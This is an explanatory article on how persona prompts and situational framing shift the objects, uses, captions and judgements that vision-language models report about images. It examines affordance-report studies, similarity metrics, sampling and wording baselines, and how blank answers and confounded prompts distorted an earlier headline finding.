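# How persona prompts change what vision-language models report about the same image, and what this means for reliability

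## Persona prompts, affordances and the ways two descriptions can differ

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about a room or a street, and describe a robot's surroundings to it. The prompt, which is the text given with the image, often contains more than a question. A persona prompt assigns the model a role or identity, such as "You are a professional chef". Situational framing states a circumstance, a purpose or a fact about the scene without assigning an identity. Either can change what a model reports about the same image.

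*Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) examines the objects and uses that models report under different personas. One example uses a photograph from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public collection of everyday scenes widely used in vision research. Under a neutral prompt, the report listed a dining table and described a flat surface for meals, work or socializing. Under a security professional persona, the report listed the same table but gave its use as "Barrier". Farzulla chose this pair as an illustration, so it shows that such differences can occur, but not how often. They are hard to interpret because neither answer is obviously wrong.

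### From image and prompt to answer

Most modern VLMs have three parts. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which documents an open model family from Alibaba, lists a vision encoder, a small connecting network called the merger, and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The merger compresses every two-by-two block of vectors into a single "visual token" of the size the language model accepts. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the previous Qwen generation places the image vectors in the language model's context in the same way as the vectors for text tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

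The language model writes its answer one token at a time. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these systems, gives the probability of each next token as

P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

where v stands for the visual tokens and t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ for all the text so far, the prompt included. The software draws a token from this distribution, or takes the likeliest one, appends it to the text and repeats. The word "chef" in a prompt is therefore among the conditions for the first word of the answer. The first word is among the conditions for the second, so a small shift early on can send the rest of a description somewhere else. The formula makes no distinction between words that set a tone and words that bear on the facts.

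The position of the question in a prompt can also change a model's answers. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of a prompt fixed and moved the question from after the image to before it. On NaturalBench, a visual question test, Qwen3-VL-8B's group accuracy, which gives credit for a set of related questions only if the model gets them all right, fell from 0.351 to 0.270. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, began answering "Yes" every time. Google's Gemma-3-27B showed no real difference, so the size of the effect depends on the model as well as on the prompt.

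The same experiments indicate where a persona prompt could affect the model's processing. These language models process input from left to right, and the internal state at each position depends only on what came earlier, so only text placed before the image can alter the states computed for the image patches. The model still uses text placed after the image when it composes the answer. Abhinandan and colleagues measured the shift in the patch states with a closeness score, on which 1 means no change of direction. Compared with the image shown alone, the states scored 0.91 on average when only a system prompt came before the image, and 0.86 when the question did too.

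A persona in the system prompt comes before the image, so both routes should be open to it. This is an inference, because the team used one fixed system prompt and never varied a persona. Shifting the patch states also does not necessarily improve the answer. When the question came before the image, the patch states moved toward the concepts in the question, but accuracy fell.

### Where personas come from in products

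In a commercial product, the persona usually sits in the system prompt, which the developer writes and the user often never sees. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers building on Claude models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends the technique under the heading "Give Claude a role". It says that a role in the system prompt focuses the model's behavior and tone, and that even one sentence makes a difference. Its example is "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." With building security in place of Python programming, this would be close to the persona that led the model to describe the dining table as a barrier.

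Users can add their own layers by choosing a personality or writing standing instructions. Besides the default, OpenAI offers Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical personalities for ChatGPT, and says on its help page that the choice affects only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the longer instruction fields hold up to 1,500 characters, and ChatGPT applies the instructions to all chats immediately. Developers can get a similar effect with system messages. A saved memory that conflicts with a personality may override or mute it.

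A line such as "I use a wheelchair" in someone's custom instructions is situational framing because it describes the user and gives the model no identity, whereas "Answer as an accessibility inspector" is a persona. The model processes both in the same token sequence as the photograph. OpenAI's statement about tone concerns its own menu and shouldn't be extended to a developer's "You are a security professional", which invites different content as well as a different manner.

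### Affordances and affordance reports

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun *affordance* for what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill", in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception. A surface affords sitting, for instance, if it is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and knee-high. Knee-high is lower for a child than for an adult, so whether a bench of a given height affords sitting depends on the length of the sitter's legs.

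Later theorists have disagreed about what an affordance is. On the view that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls standard, it is a disposition of the object, much as fragility is a disposition of glass: a stair is climbable, and climbing happens when an animal with the matching ability encounters it. Anthony Chemero argued in 2003 that an affordance is instead a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its environment, and belongs to neither alone. The dispute does not matter much for personas, because on both accounts what an object affords depends on who is there to act. In a 1984 experiment that fits either account, the psychologist W. H. Warren asked people whether they could climb stairs of various heights. Their answers were correct and varied with the length of their legs.

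A wheelchair user and a walking adult therefore face different affordances in the same room, since a step that one can climb may stop the other. The chef and the security guard are another matter. Both can eat at the dining table and both can shove it against a door. Gibson pointed out that a stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer, and that these affordances "are all consistent with one another". The table, likewise, can serve for dinner and stand in an intruder's way on the same evening. (Gibson might have preferred "obstacle" here. The chapter keeps "barrier" for things like walls, cliffs and streams, which stop a walker unless there is a door or a bridge.)

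The chef and the guard differ mostly in which affordances they notice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the term *invitations* for the small subset of affordances that are relevant at the moment and that the agent notices. An apple still affords eating to a person who is not hungry. Asking a model to answer as a chef amounts to asking for a chef's invitations, so a different answer is what the user requested.

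An affordance report is the model's text naming an object and a use for it. Farzulla uses the term to distinguish that text from physical feasibility. The reported use may be plausible or mistaken, it may be a stereotype of the role, and the object may not be in the photograph. The word "Barrier" doesn't establish that this particular table would hold a door shut, which depends on the table's weight, its position and the floor.

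### Five ways in which two reports can differ

Farzulla argues for distinguishing whether an answer exists, what the model selected for it, and how the model worded it. Splitting these further and adding truth gives five kinds of difference. In the table below, only the two uses come from real reports. The other examples are invented.

| What differs | Example for the dining-table photograph | Bearing on accuracy |
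|---|---|---|
| No answer | One prompt produces an empty list | None on what the model asserts, since it asserts nothing |
| Other objects | One report lists the table, the other a door | None if both objects are there, though an omission can mislead |
| Another name for the same object | "Dining table" and "table" | None, unless the name is wrong |
| Another use | Meals, work or socializing; "Barrier" | Open: both uses may be possible, or only one, or neither |
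| A false statement | One report adds a security camera that is not in the picture | Direct |

If a model prompted to act as a chef returns nothing for a photograph of a parking lot, it may have correctly found nothing relevant to a chef, or it may have failed to answer. Because the output is empty in both cases, researchers need to measure *availability*, which is whether the model returned a usable answer at all, separately and before they compare what the answers say.

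*Selection*, the choice of which visible objects to report, can make an accurate report incomplete. For example, a report for a wheelchair user might correctly list the table, a lamp and a window but omit the step in the doorway, and someone could get hurt. To call that report deficient, a researcher needs a standard for what this user had to know, which a second report from another persona does not provide.

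Claims about how objects can be used also need to be checked against an outside standard, such as human judges or an explicit model of what a given person can do. The clearest failures are *hallucinations*, or false statements about the image. Vo notes that ambiguous or underspecified prompts can lead VLMs to report objects, attributes or actions that the scene lacks. Persona prompts are a particular reason to suspect hallucination, because a chef prompt may call for details about cooking in a photograph that has none. Farzulla guarded against this in a later experiment by instructing the model not to invent objects to suit the role.

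Comparing two reports does not show which, if either, is false. Two reports can agree and both be wrong, for example when both personas report a lamp that is not in the image.

### Two measures of similarity

Researchers who compare thousands of reports need a score, and two are common. Jaccard similarity is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number of items in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

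If one report lists {table, chair, lamp} and another lists {table, chair, door}, they share two of the four distinct items, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. Swapping one object out of three therefore halves the score, and swapping a second lowers it to 1/5. Because the measure compares strings of letters, not meanings, "couch" and "sofa" score 0, just as "couch" and "giraffe" do.

The score for the dining-table reports depends heavily on what goes into the sets. It is 1 when the sets contain the object names, but 0 when they contain the main words of the uses, {meals, work, socializing} and {barrier}. A subtler problem is that an empty list shares nothing with any other list, so the formula gives a missing answer the same score, 0, as complete disagreement.

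Cosine similarity handles synonyms better. An encoder, a neural network separate from the VLM, turns each text into a vector; the small encoder that Farzulla used produces 384 numbers for a short text. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, here 0.4.

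A cosine of 0.5 means that the vectors representing two texts are 60 degrees apart. It does not mean that the texts share half their meaning, because the calculation does not divide them into units of meaning and count them. The value also depends on the encoder, which a true share of meaning would not. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) reports that cosine usually agrees with people about which of two pairs of sentences is more alike, but that each encoder's scores fall within their own narrow range. A fixed threshold can therefore accept most pairs with one encoder and few with another.

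Tacheny's remedy is to fit an increasing function for each encoder that converts cosine similarities to the human rating scale, using sentence pairs that people have rated. The converted scores agreed across six encoders but still shifted on two datasets with different rating practices, so even a calibrated score depends on the ratings used for calibration.

The distance has two further limits when comparing object reports. The encoder is sensitive to word order, so listing the same three objects in a different order can produce a distance above zero. It also receives only the texts, not the image, so two descriptions can be very close together even when both are false.

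### Why a persona effect needs two baselines

Suppose the neutral and security reports on a batch of photographs have an average cosine distance of 0.30 (an invented number). This figure means little on its own, because reports also differ when the role stays the same.

Two runs of the same neutral prompt with different random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random draws, might produce reports 0.25 apart, which is the *sampling baseline*. Two wordings of the security prompt, "You are a security professional" and "Take the perspective of a security professional", might produce reports 0.29 apart, which is the *wording baseline*. The persona's distance of 0.30 then exceeds the sampling baseline by 0.05 and the wording baseline by 0.01. A study that reported only the 0.30 would attribute to the role variation that mostly appears even when the role stays the same. Always choosing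 the most likely token would remove most of the sampling variation, but not the sensitivity to wording.

Farzulla computes these differences for each image, then averages them across images. The same report appears in more than one pair, so treating the pairs as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is.

The comparison also requires that only the role changes between prompts. The dining-table pair doesn't meet this requirement because it comes from an older set of prompts that varied the requested content along with the role. Part of the change from "meals" to "Barrier" may therefore be due to the difference in requested content.

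The baselines are limited because two paraphrases and two seeds cannot cover every way of phrasing a role or the full spread of a model's answers. A persona effect no larger than the baselines may still matter if it is consistent. For example, suppose rewording changes the reports in no consistent direction, while the security role shifts them toward barriers and exits every time. The average distances can be equal even though only the role has a predictable effect.

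## Which objects and uses a model reports under different personas

Farzulla's study is the most direct test so far of whether a persona changes the objects and uses that a model reports. The January 2026 version, *Semantic-First Spatial Cognition* (Farzulla, 2026), concluded that more than 90% of a model's functional description of a scene depends on context, meaning the role or goal in the prompt. In September 2026, Farzulla audited the data, withdrew that conclusion and added a new experiment. In that experiment, changing the role had slightly more effect than changing the wording in one model, and less effect in the other. The errors in the first version would be easy to repeat, so they are worth examining in detail.

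### Seven prompts and a figure of 90%

Farzulla started with 500 COCO photographs, each showing several objects, and reported results for 479 of them. An open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters received each photograph with seven different prompts and returned a structured list giving each object's name, its use and the reason for including it.

| Prompt | What it asked for | Objects returned |
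|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The three most prominent objects, with their geometry and standard functions | 1,395 |
| Chef | The three items most critical for preparing food, and their uses | 477 |
| Security professional | Three risks or defensive tools, and their uses | 1,311 |
| Four-year-old child | Three interesting things to play with | 1,422 |
| Wheelchair user | Three objects that block the path or help movement | 1,263 |
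| Emergency | A survival tool, with 30 seconds to find it | 1,181 |
| Leisure | Whatever catches the eye for enjoyment or relaxation | 1,533 |

Farzulla called all seven prompts "agentic personas", but the emergency and leisure prompts state only a circumstance, so they are situational framing. The software could not parse the output from 136 of the 3,349 requests, which left 3,213 reports.

To compare two reports on the same photograph, Farzulla pooled the words in each report's names, uses and reasons into one set and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. Seven prompts make 21 pairs of reports per photograph. Some reports were missing, which left 9,244 comparisons with a mean similarity of 0.0946. Comparing only the object names gave a mean of 0.119. Farzulla subtracted 0.0946 from 1 and concluded that 90.5% of the "functional ontology" changes when the context does.

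The percentage from that subtraction is not the share of a report's words that changed. Suppose two reports use 20 different words each and have 13 in common. Together they contain 27 different words, so their Jaccard similarity is 13/27, or 0.48. The subtraction would make the reports 52% context-dependent, even though they share about two thirds of their words. Farzulla's significance test compared the mean similarity with 0.5, and this pair would also fall below that threshold. The p-value, below 0.0001, therefore shows that the average overlap was well under one half, but not whether the persona was the cause. The word sets were also crude, since "cook" and "cooking" counted as different words, as did "surface" with and without a comma after it.

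A longer version, *Context-Dependent Affordance Computation in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026), uses other measures. When Farzulla removed common function words such as "the" and "for", the supposedly context-dependent share rose to 95.2%. With cosine similarity in place of word overlap, it fell to 58.5%. In a smaller set of repeated runs, the choice of prompt accounted for about 26% of the variance in the text vectors. The model and the seven prompts were the same throughout, so a share that ranges from 26% to 95% depends mostly on how it is measured. Farzulla acknowledged in this version that the 90% figure was specific to the metric, but kept it in the abstract.

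The January paper used this figure to argue that models process what objects are for before they process their geometry, and that robots should build a new description of their surroundings for each task instead of keeping one fixed model of the world. It concluded, "We have the computational evidence; the engineering challenge now awaits." The longer version dropped the claim about processing order because a model's answers do not reveal the order of its internal steps.

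### How blank answers lowered the average

The audit found that the model returned a correctly formatted but empty list of objects in 363 of the 3,213 parsed reports. The chef prompt produced 307 of these empty lists, and the other six prompts together produced 56.

The January paper already showed signs of this, listing 477 objects for the chef prompt and at least 1,181 for every other prompt. Each prompt had about 459 parsed reports, but about two thirds of the chef reports were empty, leaving roughly 152 with any content. The 477 objects average about three per non-empty report, as the prompt requested, so when the model answered as a chef, it gave a full answer.

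Farzulla had checked whether failures were spread unevenly across the prompts, but only among the 136 outputs that could not be parsed, which were spread evenly. Empty lists can be parsed, so the check missed them. The longer version's methods section listed them among the outputs to exclude, but the audit showed that they had stayed in.

Every comparison that included a blank report scored zero. Each report was compared with up to six others, one for each of the other prompts, so the 363 blank reports could affect at most 363 × 6 = 2,178 comparisons. They affected 2,037, because a comparison between two blanks counts only once and some of the other reports were missing. As a result, 11% of the reports affected 22% of the comparisons.

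The remaining 7,207 comparisons had a mean word similarity of about 0.121. Adding the zeros back gives the published average:

(7,207 × 0.1213 + 2,037 × 0) / 9,244 ≈ 0.0946

If a share q of the comparisons includes a blank and the rest have a mean of m, the overall average is (1 − q) × m. With the blank rate found here, a model that gave identical answers under every persona whenever it answered would score only 0.78. Anyone who read that score as a measure of content would wrongly conclude that the persona had changed about a fifth of the description.

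Comparisons that involve the chef are the most distorted. About two thirds of the chef reports are empty, so the average for any pair that includes the chef is roughly a third of what the answered reports alone would give. For this reason alone, a ranking of the personas by how much they alter a description would have put the chef near the top.

Many of the blank answers may have been sensible. The chef prompt asked for the items most critical for preparing food, and the photographs included zebras, surfboards and ski slopes. An empty list is arguably the best answer for a photograph of a zebra, but it still belongs in a count of availability, not in an average of similarity.

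Correcting for the blanks raises the mean similarity only a little, to 0.121, which is still low. Subtracting it from 1, as before, would give "88% context-dependent". If the blanks had been the only problem, the headline claim would still hold, with a slightly smaller percentage.

### The "Culinary Manifold"

The blanks undermined a second finding more. Farzulla had obtained it with Tucker decomposition, which summarizes a three-dimensional block of numbers by a few recurring patterns. The block had the 360 photographs along one side, the seven prompts along another and the 384 numbers of each report's text vector along the third. Farzulla extracted three patterns across the prompts. Each prompt has a *loading* on each pattern, which indicates how strongly and in which direction the pattern appears in that prompt's reports.

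The chef prompt had a loading of 0.95 on one of the three patterns, and no other prompt had a loading above 0.16 in absolute value. Farzulla named this pattern the "Culinary Manifold" and interpreted it as evidence that the model organizes scenes around kinds of use, with cooking as a separate dimension.

An encoder turns every empty text into the same vector, whatever the photograph shows. If most of the chef reports are empty, most of the chef's slice of the block is that one vector repeated, unlike anything in the other six slices. A method that searches for recurring patterns will find this one quickly, and would do so just as well if a different persona's reports were the empty ones.

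Based on the published counts, more than half of the photographs in this analysis had a blank chef report. The analysis used the 360 photographs with a parsed report under all seven prompts. Chef reports were blank for 307 of the 479 photographs, so at most 172 had a chef report that listed any objects. At least 360 − 172 = 188 of the photographs in the decomposition therefore had an empty chef report.

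Farzulla tested the pattern's stability by resampling the photographs 1,000 times and repeating the analysis. The chef loading barely changed, with a 95% interval from 0.948 to 0.959. Resampling can reveal when a pattern depends on a few odd photographs, but not when it depends on blanks in half the photographs, because every new sample contains about the same share of blanks. The narrow interval therefore shows that the loading is stable under resampling, but it does not support the name.

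Some culinary content was probably present, since the objects the model listed most often as a chef were refrigerators, tables, pizza and sinks. But a pattern made up largely of missing answers can't show how that content is organized. Another pattern, which Farzulla called the "Access Axis", set the child prompt (0.72) against the wheelchair prompt (−0.60). Both prompts returned plenty of objects, so missing answers are a less likely explanation for this pattern than the difference between "things to play with" and objects that "obstruct your path".

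### A different question for every role

That difference points to the main flaw in the original design, which is that the prompts for the seven personas changed the question as well as the role. The chef prompt asked about food preparation, the security prompt about risks and defensive tools, and the neutral prompt about geometry and standard functions. A model with no persona would also name different objects if one prompt requested toys and another requested obstacles. Any difference between the reports could come from the role, the question or both, and no reanalysis of the same data can separate them.

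Pooling the model's reasons with the object names and uses made the problem worse. A model asked for items critical to cooking will explain its choices in terms of cooking, so words from the question reappear in the answer and count as differences in how the model describes the scene.

For the longer version, Farzulla ran a sampling baseline on 50 of the photographs, with five seeds and four temperature settings (temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word). At the main experiment's temperature, answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.833 between two runs of the same prompt and 0.428 between two different prompts. Chance alone does not explain this gap of about 0.40, so the prompts affected the answers, but the baseline does not show which part of the prompt was responsible. Farzulla listed sensitivity to paraphrase as future work.

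A comparison with people does not strengthen the evidence either. Farzulla took 50,000 human-written descriptions of image regions from Visual Genome, a public dataset, and argued that people also describe scenes by function, so the model's behavior resembles human perception. But Farzulla had selected those descriptions by searching for functional words, which guaranteed that they would contain functional language. The most frequent "affordance keywords" also included "table", "chair", "desk" and "bed", which are just names of furniture. More importantly, nobody had asked the annotators to write as a chef or a security guard, so the dataset contains no human persona effect to compare with the model's.

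### The same question for every role

In the September experiment, Farzulla asked every persona to name exactly three visible objects and give one use for each. The experiment used 48 photographs, four personas, two wordings of each persona and two random seeds. That makes 48 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 768 requests per model, or 16 per photograph.

Sixteen reports can form 120 pairs. Farzulla used the 40 in which exactly one thing changes:

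- The persona changes, while the wording and the seed stay the same. Four personas make six pairs, and each pair occurs under two wordings and two seeds, for a total of 24.
- The wording changes, while the persona and the seed stay the same. Four personas with two seeds make 8 pairs.
- The seed changes, while the persona and the wording stay the same. Four personas with two wordings again make 8.

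For each photograph, Farzulla averaged the cosine distances within each group and took two differences:

persona minus wording = mean of the 24 persona distances − mean of the 8 wording distances

persona minus sampling = mean of the 24 persona distances − mean of the 8 seed distances

A positive value means that a new role changes the report more than a new wording or seed does. Farzulla then averaged these values over the photographs that had a complete set of reports.

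| | Qwen3.5-9B | llava:13b |
|---|---|---|
| Complete photographs, out of 48 | 37 | 32 |
| Persona minus wording | 0.0146 | −0.0266 |
| Persona minus sampling | 0.0205 | −0.0569 |

Qwen3.5-9B is a recent open model with nine billion parameters, and llava:13b is a version of LLaVA, a much older model. Farzulla ran both in quantized form, with their weights rounded to fewer digits to save memory.

Changing the persona moved Qwen's reports slightly further than rephrasing the prompt did, by 0.0146. Reports on different photographs were about 0.86 apart. The extra shift from the persona was less than 2% of that distance, so the content of the photograph affected the report far more than the persona did.

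Whether this small excess can be distinguished from zero depends on which encoder turns the reports into vectors and which method produces the confidence interval. The results are therefore consistent with either a tiny effect or none.

In the earlier data, where each role came with its own question, the difference between prompts exceeded the sampling baseline by about 0.40. When all roles got the same question, the excess for Qwen was 0.02. The model, photographs and output format also changed, and blank chef answers may have inflated the earlier figure, so the twenty-to-one ratio is not a precise measure of the question's effect. Still, most of the original difference probably came from what the prompts asked for.

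### Why LLaVA's numbers are negative

LLaVA's results suggest that its reports change more when the same prompt is run twice than when the persona is changed. This seems odd at first, because a new persona should add its own effect to the random variation between runs.

A little algebra confirms that intuition, under one condition. Scale the text vectors to length 1. Cosine distance is then half the squared straight-line distance between them. If the software draws a report a from prompt A and a report b from prompt B independently, the expected squared distance is

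E‖a − b‖² = s(A) + s(B) + ‖m(A) − m(B)‖²

Here m(A) is the average vector of all the reports prompt A could produce, and s(A) is their average squared distance from that vector. Two independent reports from A have an expected squared distance of 2s(A), and two from B have 2s(B), so the average of the same-prompt distances is s(A) + s(B). Changing the prompt adds only the last term, which is a square, so the expected value of persona minus sampling cannot be negative.

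LLaVA's −0.0569 must therefore have another source. It could be chance, given only 32 photographs, but a more likely source is that the two reports in a persona pair share a seed, meaning the software used the same sequence of random numbers for both. When two prompts differ by only a few words, the same random numbers will often lead to the same choices, making the reports more alike than independent ones would be. The pairs in the sampling baseline have different seeds, so they lack this added similarity.

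The other LLaVA figure fits this explanation. Subtracting one contrast from the other shows that rewording the prompt while keeping the seed fixed changed the reports by 0.030 less than changing the seed did. If the draws were independent, the expected difference for rewording could not be negative either.

So persona minus sampling is biased against finding a persona effect for both models, and Qwen's 0.0205 may be too low. The 16 reports on each photograph contain another 24 pairs with different personas, the same wording and different seeds, which would give a fairer comparison. Of the two published contrasts, persona minus wording is better because both sides compare reports generated with the same seed. It can also be truly negative if a paraphrase shifts the average report more than a new role does, which seems to have happened for LLaVA on these photographs.

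### What a small average can hide

Farzulla's results do not establish that personas have no effect on what models report. To show that, researchers have to set an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference they will treat as negligible, before looking at the data, and then find that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Farzulla set no margin, so a contrast near zero means only that the experiment did not find a clear effect. This can happen because personas have little or no effect or because the experiment was small.

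The average also covers all six pairs of personas, and some pairs may differ more than others. If three of the four personas produced the same reports and the fourth stood out, only the three pairs that include the fourth would show an excess. An excess of about 0.03 in each of those pairs would produce the 0.0146 average measured for Qwen. For anyone planning to use the fourth persona, the relevant figure would then be about 0.03, twice the average.

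A photograph was excluded if any one of its 16 reports was missing, which removed 11 of the 48 photographs for Qwen and 16 for LLaVA. If failures were independent, a failure rate of about 1.6% per request would be enough to produce Qwen's losses, and about 2.5% would produce LLaVA's. But if one persona makes a model fail on certain kinds of scene, the analysis leaves out those scenes, and its results could describe only photographs on which every persona worked. The blanks under the chef persona are a reason to count failures separately for each persona.

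Farzulla's prompt tells the model not to invent objects to suit the role. This keeps hallucinations out of a measurement of selection, but it also suppresses one way a persona could do harm, and a developer who writes "You are a professional chef" into a product may well add no such warning. Asking for exactly three objects could also hide differences between personas. In a photograph dominated by a table, a person and a dog, the model may name those three under all four personas and differ only in what it would have listed fourth. But when nothing in the image is relevant to the role, the model must still name three objects, which could create differences that a free description would not have. The experiment can't show which effect was stronger.

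No person checked the reports in Farzulla's experiment against the photographs, so it is unknown whether the objects were there, whether the stated uses were possible, or whether either kind of error was more common under some personas. The experiment also had no human descriptions to compare the reports with, unlike *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026), which compared descriptions from 18 VLMs with those of more than 2,000 people.

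### Larger and newer models

Two small, quantized models are a narrow basis for conclusions about the systems most people now use. No published study appears to have repeated Farzulla's test, which collects free-form reports of objects and uses, on the frontier models of 2026. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) covers 14 models but compares persona answers with people's measured abilities. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (Jia, Jia and colleagues, 2026) scores the objects named in captions, but it tests personality traits instead of occupations and uses an older seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. On one photo collection, the score was 65.1 without a personality and between 64.4 and 67.7 with one. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (2026) includes a comparison with no-persona descriptions, but only as context, because it does not definitively separate the effect of a persona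 from random variation.

The closest evidence on current models concerns web pages. *Persona Lenses* (Shin, 2026) gave models a screenshot with numbered elements and a one-sentence profile of a person, then asked in what order that person would look at the elements and for how long. Each profile had two versions, which differed only in whether the person was passionate about or averse to a particular subject. The persona effect is the share of viewing time the model assigns to the section of the page on that subject for the passionate version, minus the share for the averse version. The figures below come from six pages and ten profiles.

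| Model | Fashion | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.066 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.182 | 0.169 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.366 | 0.212 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0.266 | 0.179 |
| GPT-6.1-terra | 0.555 | 0.420 |

With GPT-6.1-terra, the share of simulated viewing time spent on the fashion section was 55.5 percentage points higher for the fashion enthusiast than for the person who dislikes fashion. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the difference between the two personas was five to seven times as large in the larger model as in the smaller one. If a persona's effect on which objects a model selects in photographs also grows with model size, the results from Farzulla's models would understate that effect in large models.

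Qwen3.5-9B appears in both studies, and the difference in instructions explains its seemingly contradictory results. Shin asked the model to simulate a specific person's attention, so the task was to choose what to look at based on the profile. Farzulla asked for three visible objects and discouraged additions made to fit the role. Evidently, a persona can change what the model selects when the prompt requests it, but mostly does not when the prompt simply asks what is there. An instruction in a real product could fall anywhere between the two.

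Shin's numbers may not apply to photographs. A model can match the word "fashion" in a profile to the heading "Fashion" on a web page, but a photograph of a kitchen has no label that says "cooking". When Shin removed the topic names from copies of the generated test pages in a follow-up analysis, the effect in the 32-billion-parameter model fell by about 70%. The study also has no recordings of where real enthusiasts and skeptics look, so a larger effect is not necessarily more realistic.

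In a variation of the same study, Shin had the model first write a short note about what the person would look at on the page, then included the note with the request. The note considerably strengthened the effect of relevant interests, but it also made the simulated gaze respond to irrelevant attributes with no counterpart on the page, such as a liking for knitting or a sleep schedule. These effects were 5 to 12% as large as the effect for sports. Swapping the order of two phrases in the profile moved the gaze by about as much when the note was included, and by far less without it. Many current systems reason in text before they answer, so a persona may influence their reports more than it influenced the short, direct lists in Farzulla's experiment.

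## Captions, labels and judgements of the same city scenes under 24 personas

Farzulla's same-question experiment asked only for objects and their uses, so it could not compare a persona's effect on a description with its effect on an opinion. Two studies from 2026 collected a description and an opinion in the same answer. *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (da Silva, Minetto and colleagues, April 2026) had a model take on 24 personas and rate how positive or negative city photographs seemed. In May, *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, by some of the same researchers, analyzed the text accompanying the ratings and added a second model. It concluded that a persona changes a model's interpretation of a scene much more than its description. The results support this, but the prompt also told the models to keep the persona out of the description.

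### Four outputs for each photograph

The 24 personas cover every combination of two genders, two income levels (low and high), two political leanings (conservative and progressive) and three personalities (analytical, empathetic and pragmatic). The team ran each persona 50 times on each of 50 photographs, for a planned 60,000 annotations per model. They used two small, open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma4-E4B. Only 293 annotations failed across both models. The photographs came from PerceptSent, a collection of 5,000 urban images, each already rated by five people.

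The system prompt listed the four attributes and instructed the model to be that person, to evaluate the image as that person would and not to break character. The model then returned:

- a sentiment label on a five-point scale from Negative to Positive
- one to five perception tags, such as "Abandoned", from a fixed list of 593
- a caption of one or two sentences
- a one-sentence justification of the sentiment label

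The 50 repetitions that both papers call "agents" are requests with an identical prompt, the same random seed and a low temperature of 0.1. The team attributes the remaining variation to tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic. These differences can grow while the model reasons, so two runs may still produce different sentences.

### The Diagonal Strength Index

The team compared outputs for the same photograph, using cosine similarity for captions and justifications and Jaccard similarity for tags. It excluded the 13 empty tag lists instead of scoring them as zero, which avoids the error that lowered Farzulla's original average.

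The averages fill a table with 24 rows and 24 columns, one for each persona. A cell on the diagonal holds the average similarity between repeated runs of one persona, and every other cell holds the average similarity between two different personas. The Diagonal Strength Index (DSI) compares the average of the diagonal cells, μ_D, with the average of the others, μ_O:

DSI = (μ_D − μ_O) / μ_D

For Qwen3-VL's captions, the averages were 0.8928 and 0.8719:

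DSI = (0.8928 − 0.8719) / 0.8928 ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%

Captions from two different personas were, on average, 2.3% less similar than captions from the same persona. The index was much higher for the other outputs.

| Output | Qwen3-VL | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Perception tags | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Justifications | 14.9% | 30.0% |

Only the captions and justifications share a similarity measure, so the tags' place between them is not a precise ranking.

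Dividing by the similarity makes the captions look especially stable because their similarity is high. Two Qwen3-VL captions from different personas were 0.128 apart in cosine distance, 20% further than two from separate runs of the same persona (1 − 0.8928 = 0.107). The other rows in the next table are estimates calculated from each DSI and the published average similarity across all persona outputs.

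| Output | Distance, same persona | Distance, different personas | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL captions | 0.107 | 0.128 | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL justifications | 0.34 | 0.44 | 29% |
| Gemma4 captions | 0.063 | 0.097 | 55% |
| Gemma4 justifications | 0.16 | 0.41 | 150% |

Justifications still change more than captions in both models, but for Qwen3-VL the contrast is much weaker than 14.9% against 2.3% suggests, because its justifications vary a lot even when the persona stays the same. Gemma4's justifications are fairly consistent when the same persona is repeated, and a new persona changes them considerably.

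The diagonal is a weak sampling baseline because every run used the same seed. Repeated runs of one persona probably differed less than they would have with new seeds, which makes the personas look more distinct. Neither study reworded its persona prompts, so there is no wording baseline.

### Income matters most and gender least

The team also examined each attribute separately. For income, it took the average similarity between annotations from personas with the same income level and subtracted the average similarity between annotations from personas with different levels. A larger difference means the attribute matters more. The first number in each cell below is for Qwen3-VL and the second is for Gemma4.

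| Attribute | Captions | Tags | Justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.014 / 0.021 | 0.036 / 0.107 | 0.062 / 0.101 |
| Politics | 0.007 / 0.009 | 0.017 / 0.065 | 0.044 / 0.056 |
| Personality | 0.003 / 0.007 | 0.012 / 0.047 | 0.023 / 0.063 |
| Gender | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.003 / 0.010 | 0.002 / 0.007 |

For gender in Qwen3-VL, there was no clear gap between description and interpretation: the effect was about 0.002 on both captions and justifications.

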